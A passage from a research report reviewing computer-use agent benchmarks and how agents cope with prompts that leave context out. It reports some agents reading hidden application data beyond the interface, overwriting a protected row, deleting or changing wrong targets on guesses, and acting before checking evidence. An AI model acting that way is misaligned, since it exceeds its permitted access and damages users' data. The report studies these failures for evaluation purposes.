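*WebArena Verified* does the same for WebArena. It reviews all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions, stops accepting replies merely because they contain the right text, and adds checks of the site's stored data for tasks that change something. On the one agent tested, these changes reduced wrong rejections by about 11%.

Under the new procedure described in the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the agent must answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the task type, the outcome and any data it found. The grader standardises the values, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. It also checks a log of the traffic between the browser and the website to see which pages the agent opened and what it changed.

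These checks can also remove false passes. In some tasks that asked for information, the original checker tested only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting the information. That agent now fails because its answer has the wrong task type and no data. The drawback is that agents must also describe their work correctly in a format no ordinary user would ask for, although ServiceNow says current models rarely have trouble with that.

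The repaired edition isn't fully reproducible either. *Web$hell*, a 2026 paper on a different way for agents to use websites, reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that its researchers were unable to download. Some developers have made their own corrections instead. The Surfer 2 team changed 71 WebArena tasks with faulty labels before scoring its agent. A score on a privately corrected test isn't comparable with anyone else's, even if all the changes are improvements.

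ServiceNow's edition reduces this problem by attaching a version number and checksums to every result. The checksums are short codes that change if anyone alters the tasks or the grader. Because the grader works from saved answers and traffic logs, researchers can also regrade old runs after a repair without paying to run the agent again. Traffic logs would not be enough for the analyst's map, because selecting a layer or drawing a region may change only what is in the browser. A benchmark built on such a map would also have to save the starting state, the final state and the screenshots. Other researchers could then check the passes as carefully as Dong's and Gan's teams checked the failures.

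## How well do agents do when the prompt leaves the context out?

Researchers can test whether an agent reads the system state by changing that state and repeating the request. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten Windows programs and websites, including Word, Excel, the VLC media player and YouTube. It has 111 tasks with an ordinary starting point and 500 more made by altering those starting points while keeping the user's goal the same.

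Before the agent begins an altered task, a short script clicks or types in the program. The changes are of three types:

- **Add-step:** the script leaves the program somewhere unrelated, so the agent has to do extra work to get back.
- **Trim-step:** the script completes part of the task in advance.
- **Adjust-step:** the script makes a small, distracting change, such as opening the wrong tab.

Suppose a task involves opening a drop-down menu that the script has already opened. An agent that follows the usual plan without checking whether the menu is open will click it and close it.

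Four people judged whether each run had succeeded. Combining the results for all ten applications gives these success rates:

| Who did the task | Ordinary start | Altered start |
|---|---|---|
| People who had watched a tutorial once | 91.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.1, in the researchers' harness | 67.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the researchers' harness | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the Agent S2 harness | 45.0% | 31.8% |
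| GPT-4o, in the researchers' harness | 43.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5.1 lost about 27 points and people lost 8. Some of the drop comes from extra work, since GPT-5.1 did worst on add-step tasks, completing 34.1%. Trim-step tasks leave the agent with less to do, but GPT-5.1 still completed only 52.1% of them. This is the study's best evidence that agents misjudge their starting state. It isn't conclusive, because long tasks are the easiest to part-complete and may have been harder to begin with.

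The agents also received the subtitles of a tutorial video. A plan based on a tutorial presumably assumes the tutorial's starting point, so the subtitles may have contributed to some of the failures.

Zhao and colleagues' harness includes a component that checks the screen before each step and decides whether to carry out, skip or rewrite it. Removing this component lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 43.2% to 29.7% on ordinary starts, and from 22.2% to 17.6% on altered ones. The component helped more with expected states although it was meant for unexpected ones, perhaps because it mainly catches ordinary planning mistakes.

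Most of these tasks aren't state-dependent in this report's sense, because the altered state changes the steps but not the correct result. For example, one request asks the agent to compress a named video file to a stated format. The tests therefore measure how well agents notice their starting state, but not whether they can work out what a word like "here" refers to. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, is also several generations old.

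### A test with longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, leaves much more for the agent to find. It has 108 tasks from office work, research, engineering, video editing and other fields. The median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The 1.6-hour figure is rough, because two annotators estimated a range for each task, such as "2–5 hours", and the researchers combined the midpoints.

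The lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Like MyPCBench, the benchmark fills them with consistent records about the user. The harness can also deliver new emails and chat messages while the agent works, and a simulated user can answer some questions.

After the run, the grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Code determines most of the score, and a language model with a yes-or-no checklist determines the other 11.53%. Before the lab accepted a task, two people completed it to check that it was possible and that the checkpoints made sense.

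### The expense claim

In one task, the user wants to claim the costs of attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The expense system requires an employee number and a cost centre, which aren't in the prompt. The user says only that the agent "may refer to my previously submitted report for my personal particulars".

The researchers describe a run that took 493 steps:

1. The agent reads the reimbursement guidelines, which are already open, and finds the account code for each type of expense.
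2. It opens the receipts in the user's email. One lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, which is the figure the agent needs.
3. At step 139, it opens an earlier expense report and finds the employee number and cost centre.
4. At step 249, it filters the bank records to show only travel and matches four charges to the receipts.
5. It writes a program that assembles screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
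6. It fills in the claim, attaches the documents and submits it at step 492.

The run scored 0.76 out of 1. The agent found the employee details, but it made mistakes with the location used for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

The task is state-dependent because changing the cost centre in the earlier report would change the correct claim without changing the prompt. But the prompt specifies where to look. The equivalent request on the analyst's map would be "Detect all objects in the region I drew", which is easier than "Detect all objects here" because the agent doesn't have to choose between the region and the visible area.

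The starting state doesn't always contain all of the context either. In another task, an accountant asks the agent to complete a purchase-order form using rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. While the agent works, the manager raises the hardware budget limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will follow the old rules. The correct result for such a task depends on the prompt q, the starting state s₀ and the later messages m, so it is R(q, s₀, m) instead of R(q, s₀).

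Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed one of the late approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Besides finding the context, an agent therefore has to keep it up to date and use it without damaging anything else.

### Scores in June and since

Claude Opus 4.8 did best at launch, completing 20.6% of tasks in full, with a partial score of 54.8%, under a 500-step limit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% in full and had a partial score of 49.5%.

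Later reports are easy to misread because they don't all use the same measure. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full, while Steel.dev, a website that tracks published results, ranks agents by partial score. The table combines Steel.dev's list with the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a company that helped develop the benchmark.

| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Who ran it, and on what |
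|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI, version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI, version not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Leaderboard entry, version not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Leaderboard entry, version not stated |
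| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August version with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline part of the August version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google, offline part of the August version, best of three runs |

Agents have clearly improved a lot since June, but the exact order of the models is much less certain because the August version changed both tasks and grading. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at the same reasoning setting, with results 13 points apart on tasks completed in full and no explanation for the difference. Neither 44.33% nor the launch score of 20.6% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so those runs probably left out a few tasks or averaged several attempts.

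GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is more fairly compared with the 70.2% that OpenAI's launch table lists for Opus 5 on the same offline tasks than with Opus 5's 44.33%. Astra's score includes partial credit, while the 44.33% counts only finished tasks. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

The two measures together show how close the failed runs came. If F is the share of tasks completed in full and P is the partial score, the average score on unfinished tasks is

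(P − F) / (1 − F)

Opus 4.8 scored about 43% at launch, and the higher-scoring Opus 5 entry is at about 60%. Opus 5 finishes more tasks and gets further on the ones it fails.

On 27 November, Steel.dev's list had no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. The leaderboard and the list give only overall scores, so they can't show whether newer models are better at finding missing context.

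### Do agents do worst when the state is hidden?

XLANG Lab tagged every task with one or more of ten "challenge phenomena". The most relevant here is implicit-state inference, which applies to 43 tasks. In these, the agent needs information that neither the prompt nor any single obvious source supplies, so it has to work out where to look, such as in an earlier form, a log or a database.

The table gives launch scores for two models, with the partial score first and the share of tasks completed in full second. The researchers group the first four rows as tasks about hidden state.

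| Phenomenon | What the agent has to deal with | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit-state inference | Necessary information missing from the prompt | 43 | 50.4%, 18.6% | 47.3%, 14.0% |
| Multi-item state tracking | Many rows, events or records to keep correct | 43 | 52.5%, 11.6% | 50.6%, 14.0% |
| Conflict disambiguation | Sources that disagree or are out of date | 39 | 48.0%, 15.4% | 51.4%, 20.5% |
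| Dynamic environment | Messages that change the task midway | 10 | 45.1%, 30.0% | 46.2%, 30.0% |
| Cross-source reasoning | Facts to match across several sources | 46 | 52.9%, 13.0% | 52.4%, 13.0% |
| Visual-spatial precision | Exact positions, shapes or timing | 45 | 43.9%, 13.3% | 51.2%, 11.1% |
| Multimodal editing | Images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0%, 13.3% | 47.0%, 6.7% |
| Tutorial following | A guide, a video or earlier work to imitate | 22 | 43.2%, 9.1% | 37.5%, 9.1% |
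| Streaming interaction | A screen that changes before the agent can click | 6 | 36.1%, 33.3% | 57.8%, 50.0% |
| Proactive interaction | Gaps or faults to ask the user about | 6 | 52.0%, 16.7% | 43.1%, 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 108 | 49.1%, 13.9% | 49.5%, 13.0% |

The scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that agents struggle most with hidden state. Across the five models in their full table, the average partial score is 36.6% on implicit-state tasks and 36.8% on all tasks. The lowest averages are for streaming interaction (21.0%), dynamic environments (29.5%) and tutorial following (31.0%). Of these, only dynamic environments are in the hidden-state group.

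The conclusion rests mainly on a different analysis. A low score doesn't show which difficulty caused the failure, so the researchers examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each difficulty in a task, they gave the run one of three labels:

- **Handled** means that the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it. GPT-5.5 got this label for cross-source reasoning when it added project presentations from email attachments to a calendar and removed only the personal events that clashed.
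- **Blocked** means that the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it. MiniMax M3 got this label on the purchase-order task, where it found some of the manager's corrections but missed a late approval.
- **Untested** means that the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or found a way around it. GPT-5.5 passed a task involving a browser game by writing a script that read the screen and pressed the keys, so its success didn't show that it could react to a moving image.

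These labels are better evidence about causes than the raw scores. The two analyses can also both be right, since an agent that fails because of one hidden fact can still pass most of the other checkpoints. But the researchers' chart shows each label as a share of all runs, and that share depends partly on how many agents reach the difficulty at all. If B runs are blocked and H are handled, the failure rate among the runs that reached it is

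B / (B + H)

Suppose four of ten runs are blocked, one is handled and five are untested. The blocked share is 40%, but agents failed in four of the five runs that tested the difficulty, or 80%. Comparing phenomena by blocked share alone can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Agents also sometimes find hidden information through routes that an ordinary user wouldn't use. GPT-5.5 extracted hidden application data in 16 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 14, mostly by reading data that the browser held but didn't display. The researchers treat this as a safety problem. Passing a hidden-state task therefore doesn't always show that the agent could find the information through the interface.

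### Why the tags can't isolate the cause

GPT-6 Astra earned partial-credit scores of 98% on Artificial Analysis's office tasks, whose briefs say what to put where, and 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*. Missing context may explain some of the gap, but the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks are also much longer, and length has a large effect. At launch, GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of the tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that would take over 163 minutes. Opus 4.7 fell from 20.0% to zero.

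The same problem affects comparisons between tags. If one group of tasks were all short, and another were half short and half from the longest category, the groups would score 24% and 12% at GPT-5.5's rates, even if they were equally explicit about their context. XLANG Lab's tables break scores down by tag and by length, but not by both at once.

Other differences between the tasks could hide a real effect. Tasks without the implicit-state tag include video editing and 3D design, which agents find hard for unrelated reasons. Tasks also have an average of 2.7 tags each, so one with hidden information may also have conflicting records and a tutorial.

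Opus 4.7 completed 8 of the 43 tasks tagged as implicit-state (18.6%) and about 7 of the other 65 (10.8%). The higher success rate on tasks with missing information is surprising, but with so few tasks, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so this comparison can't show whether hidden state helps, hurts or makes no difference.

### The same task, with and without its context

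A better experiment would give an agent the same task twice from the same starting state, once with the context in the prompt and once with it left in the software. Earlier tests each do part of this. WorldGUI varies the starting state, but its prompts already include what the user wants. EgoUseBench compares requests with and without written context, but the context is in a video rather than in the software. ElderBench compares both versions of phone requests, but it does so on only 13 tasks, and the rewriting also tidied the wording.

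For the analyst's map, the two prompts could be:

- "Count the vessels here and export them."
- "Count the vessels between 37.93 and 37.95 north and between 23.60 and 23.65 east, in the imagery from 3 May, and export them."

In both cases, the map shows the harbour, the imagery from 3 May is loaded, and the grader requires the same count and file. The pair of results then helps to locate the problem:

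| Context written out | Context left in the state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The agent can find the context and do the work |
| Pass | Fail | The agent has trouble finding or using the context |
| Fail | Fail | Something else is wrong, such as the detection or the export |
| Fail | Pass | Chance, or a misleading written version |

The drop in success rate when the prompt leaves out the context instead of writing it out equals the share of pairs in the second row minus the share in the fourth.

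For this experiment, the researchers should vary the map view and the imagery, as in the earlier example with two views and two dates, so that an agent can't succeed by always giving the same answer. They should also change the written context to match each state and run every version several times.

The prompt that includes the context should add only the missing facts, not a method or clearer phrasing. One control would be to test another pair of prompts that both contain the context, one in the user's original style and one in the tidier style. Any difference in performance would come from the wording.

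Testing agents on the same tasks with and without the context in the prompt also gives a more precise estimate than comparing tagged tasks with untagged ones. Suppose an agent passes 20% of 108 tasks only when the context is written out, and 5% only when it isn't. Leaving the context out then lowers the pass rate by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. If the researchers instead compared 43 tagged tasks with 65 untagged ones, and agents completed around a fifth of each, the margin would be about 15 points. The difference in pass rates would also reflect every other difference between the two groups.

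A third version would help distinguish failures to find the source from failures to read it. In the expense claim, the prompt could give the employee number and cost centre, mention the earlier report, or do neither. If agents do well when the prompt mentions the report but badly when it doesn't, they have trouble knowing where to look. If they do well only when the prompt gives the employee number and cost centre, the problem is more likely to be in opening the report, reading it or remembering its contents.

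Writing the context into the prompt also shortens the task, because the agent can skip the search. The extra steps needed to find missing context are part of what makes the task harder, but the step limit should be high enough that the agent doesn't fail the longer version merely because it runs out of steps.

On very long tasks, an agent may fail both versions for reasons unrelated to the missing facts, so the share completed in full would not be very informative. The grader could separately check the parts of the result that depend on those facts. For the expense claim, these are the employee number and cost centre, which the agent can get right even if it forgets an attachment.

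Long tasks are also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at launch. At that price, running three versions of each of the 43 implicit-state tasks five times would cost about $47,000, so short map tasks would be a cheaper place to start.

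## What should an agent do when the state does not settle what is meant?

Comparing prompts with and without the context makes sense only if the agent can find the missing facts in the software. Sometimes it can't, because the state allows several readings of the request, or none. Let C be the set of things that a word such as "here" could reasonably refer to, given the request and everything the agent can find out. The best response depends mainly on how many members C has and whether C has changed since the user spoke.

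| Situation | On the analyst's map | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The state fixes the referent (C has one member) | The analyst has drawn one region, around the harbour | Looks it up and carries on |
| The state allows several (C has more than one) | There are two regions, around the harbour and the anchorage, and neither is selected | Asks which one |
| The state has changed since the request | The analyst redraws the region while the detector is running | Looks again, and redoes whatever no longer fits |
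| The thing named doesn't exist (C is empty) | "Count the ships in the June layer", but there is no June layer | Checks, then declines and explains what is missing |

An agent with two candidate regions doesn't always need to ask which one is meant. If the regions overlap and every ship lies in the overlap, both readings give the same count. The agent could also count the ships in each region and report both numbers, which may be less trouble for the analyst than answering a question. Reporting both wouldn't work for a request like "Delete the detections here".

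Not every change matters. If the analyst pans the map after making the request, "here" presumably still refers to the same place, but if they redraw the region, they probably want a different area. In the last row, the agent has to check the list of layers before it declines, whereas it could reject GeoLLM-QA's request about Atlantis without looking at the map.

### What does a question cost?

A simple rule is to ask when

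p × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes a minute of the analyst's time and a search of the wrong region wastes ten. The agent should then ask if it thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would delete a week of annotations, even a 1% chance justifies the question.

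Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, identify three parts of c: a question interrupts someone, holds up the work until they reply, and erodes their trust if it happens too often. To test whether an agent responds to these drawbacks, the researchers removed details from 100 tool-calling tasks and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 question a simulated user. They described this user to the agent in different ways and ran each version 300 times. Without any questions, the agent's average partial score was 39.3%.

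| What the agent learned about the user | Questions asked | Gain in partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked fewer questions when the user was busy. Additional questions became less useful as the total grew. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3.

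### Taking details out of a prompt

Pu and colleagues built their 285 test prompts from tasks in three existing benchmarks.

1. A language model marks the pieces of information in a prompt and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context. It estimates how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. The model rewrites the prompt without one or two of these pieces. It can delete the detail or replace it with a vague or generic phrase. For example, an instruction to colour a header sky blue might lose the colour altogether, or ask for "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".
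3. Agents attempt each new prompt several times. If they always fail, the missing detail is "outcome-critical". If they always succeed, it is "benign", and if the results vary, it is "divergent". A language model also removes prompts that have become different but valid tasks, as when "find users aged 18 to 34" turns into "find all users".

Testing agents on the prompts is a sensible way to find out whether they can recover a missing detail, since a writer may not realise that a file listing reveals it. But the labels depend on which agents are tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 45% of the coding tasks labelled outcome-critical, without asking any questions.

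In a trial, Gemini 3 Flash passed 19.2% of the office tasks when the prompts contained vague phrases, compared with 29.6% when words were deleted instead. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages agents to make a confident assumption, whereas a gap may be easier to notice. "Here" could have the same effect, because it also seems to refer to something definite. The final 285 prompts all use deletion, so results on them may understate this problem.

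### Which gaps do the most damage?

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of missing information more systematically. It uses seven versions of each of 48 command-line and office tasks. One version is fully specified, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents completed the work in 77.0% of runs and did so within the rules in 76.5%.

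| What the prompt leaves open | Work completed | Completed within the rules | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

In this study, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information, which is the opposite of the result with Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies remove information differently. Huang and colleagues also edit what the tools show and leave misleading sources in place.

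The context rows are the most relevant to the analyst's map, where the question is whether to look or ask. In the published example, the agent has to summarise sales. The full prompt identifies the authoritative data source, the ambiguous one tells the agent to work it out from the available sources, and the one with missing context doesn't mention the choice. But all three versions offer the same seven tools, including separate ones for "primary" data, "adjacent" context and "archive" context, and forbid using adjacent or archive material as the authoritative source. A careful agent could therefore identify the source without asking.

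The output format is harder to recover. Only the full prompt includes a sample of the required summary, with regional totals. If those are the real totals, the full prompt contains the answer as well as the context, so the drop in success overstates the effect of losing the context. One example can't show how common this is across the 48 tasks.

Agents searched more when the context was ambiguous, using an average of 181,000 tokens, compared with 107,000 with full instructions. On 27 tasks with suitable records, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness consulted a misleading source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context and 1.2% with full instructions. It still finished the task in about half of the runs where it consulted a misleading source.

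The 0% for missing constraints mostly results from the grading. In a scheduling task, the full prompt forbids agents to open certain private profiles. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and even encourages the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seems useful. The grader still fails the run if the agent opens one of those profiles, although the agent has no way of discovering the ban.

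Nobody answers the agents' questions in this test, so an agent that asks and waits fails. Huang and colleagues estimate how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. Estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 19.4% to 29.1% when the context is missing. Most of the loss remains even though the estimate assumes that every answer would have restored all the missing information, because agents asked in so few runs.

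How often a model asks also depends on its harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs with incomplete prompts in the NullClaw harness and in 3.0% in OpenClaw. A developer who wants an agent to ask more may be able to change the harness instead of the model.

### Acting on the wrong target

Some wrong guesses do lasting damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests such as deleting an old branch of a software project. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of software-operations tasks. Each family has 32 prompts and a single environment, so only the wording changes. The prompts vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared one. They range from naming a unique target to using a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several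 objects. A program compares the environment before and after each run.

When the prompt named the target, agents affected a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 75.1% when the wording was least precise. The share of runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. As a share of all runs, wrong-target actions therefore rose from about 7% to about 45%.

Ji and colleagues' summary figure is that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this also covers only runs in which agents acted. Across all runs, 27.0 to 46.3% crossed a boundary, depending on the model and harness.

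Agents varied widely in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7% of runs in OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's harness gives it a dedicated way to ask.

By the rule above, agents should become more cautious as L grows. They were barely more cautious on shared systems, acting in 64.0% of runs compared with 65.5% on contained ones. Only the wording indicated the greater danger, so a stronger signal might have had more effect.

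These are coding agents, which can list the candidate branches or files as text. An agent using the map's interface would also have to notice the second region on the screen. But the models are small or old, and stronger ones may guess less often.

### The same sweets on different evidence

EgoUseBench includes requests whose meaning the user's surroundings don't settle. In its online setting, Chen and colleagues play the smart-glasses recording while the agent works, advancing it eight seconds with each step. Of the 200 tasks, 142 involve a change to the request and 30 add new visual evidence. In the other 28, the wearer's words fit more than one object, and the agent can ask which one they mean. Six models averaged 63.4% overall, almost the same as when they had the whole recording in advance.

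In one of the 28 ambiguous tasks, the wearer asks for the candy "right next to" a blue Airheads bag. Trolli candy is on the left of the bag and Russell Stover is on the right. GPT-6.1 Terra asks which one, learns that the wearer means the one on the left, and adds Trolli to the cart. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash add Trolli without asking. All four pass because the grader checks only the cart.

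Across the six models, agents asked a question in just three of 168 runs on the ambiguous tasks, but they passed 105 of the runs. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 of the passes and found that in 69, the agent chose an item while at least two readings still called for different items.

The agents weren't guessing at random. Terra passed 23 of the 28 tasks. If each task had two equally likely readings, random guessing would do that well only about once in 2,000 attempts. Perhaps one reading was often more natural, or the shop's search results favoured it.

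A writer could remove this advantage, as with the two map views, by running the task once with a simulated user who means Trolli and once with one who means Russell Stover.

### Looking again

In 15 of the tasks with new visual evidence, later footage shows that an earlier choice would be wrong, although the wearer says nothing more. Terra passed 13 of them and Kimi K2.6 passed one.

Responding to a change can also mean undoing finished work. In 149 runs, a new request or scene arrived when the website already satisfied the original goal but not the revised one. Agents failed to reach the revised goal in 42 of these. For example, Terra saved a guide to repainting, and the wearer then asked for one that also covered surface preparation. Terra found and saved a suitable guide but left the old one in the playlist, so the run failed. On the analyst's map, the equivalent mistake would be to run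 the detector on the redrawn region but leave the old detections in place.

Drawing the agent's attention to a change can cause errors. Chen and colleagues compared a bare alert with one that also described the new scene. The description helped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on five tasks where it needed to change its choice, but caused it to fail three where the original choice was still right. In one of those three, the wearer asked about a blue-and-white shirt, then put it down and picked up a red-and-black one, and the agent wrongly switched to the second shirt.

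### Is the evidence about the right object?

An agent may also check one item and then act on another. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund. Before refunding charge C2, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and how much it is for. Looking up charge C1 doesn't establish any of this, even if the amounts match. A map agent would make the same mistake if it read the date of one image layer and then ran the detector on another.

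SafeActBench is a benchmark of 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In the 131 cases that call for a single action, the ten combinations of model and harness had much more trouble checking before they acted than carrying out the action. They acted before gathering the required evidence in 37.0 to 66.9% of the runs in which they attempted the action. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten carried out the action correctly at least 93.2% of the time.

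The rate of premature action counts both agents that checked the wrong object and agents that checked nothing. It may also count some reasonable behaviour, because the agents never see the list of required evidence and its writer may have demanded more checks than a sensible person would make. A separate experiment avoids part of this problem by making a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of those runs.

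SafeActBench also has 175 cases in which the agent shouldn't act. To pass, it has to complete the relevant investigation and then stop. This is a better test of declining than one that rewards any refusal, because an agent that gives up on everything will fail. The success rate ranged from 34.3 to 72.6%, and agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7 to 62.9% of runs. Under the same rule, an agent that claimed there was no June layer without opening the list of layers would fail even though it was right. The cases mostly depend on whether the conditions for an action hold, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents handle requests for things that don't exist.

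Agents did far better when they only had to judge a proposed action from fixed information than when they had to investigate and act themselves. Three of the combinations answered at least 95% of the judgment questions correctly but succeeded in at most 52% of runs when they had to handle the same cases themselves.

### Who answers the agent's questions?

Hiring people to answer thousands of questions would be slow and expensive, and their answers would vary. Benchmark writers therefore simulate the user, and how they do this affects the scores.

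On ambiguous tasks, EgoUseBench answers the agent's first question with a fixed clarification, whatever the agent asks. In a task about candy, for example, an agent that asked "Shall I start?" would learn that the wearer meant the one on the left. Every agent that asks gets the same information, but the test can't distinguish a useful question from a pointless one.

Pu and colleagues simulate the user with a language model that has the original prompt and the deleted details. It answers questions about those details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. This rewards relevant questions, but the "best judgement" reply also suggests to the agent that a detail doesn't matter. The simulated user also knows every missing fact, whereas someone filing an expense claim might not remember the cost centre.

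A language model that plays the user can also make mistakes. ToolSandbox's simulated user sometimes invented facts, and MM-ToolSandBox's made more errors with some agents than with others, which can distort a ranking of agents. Such effects are hard to detect with few tasks, such as the six in OSWorld 2.0 that involve gaps or faults the agent should ask the user about.

Finally, a simulated user replies at once and never gets annoyed, so c is effectively zero unless the benchmark counts the questions. In Pu and colleagues' tool-calling tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points. GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Sonnet about 0.8. Judged by the gain alone, the two models did equally well, but a human analyst would have had to answer about twice as many questions from GPT-5.2.
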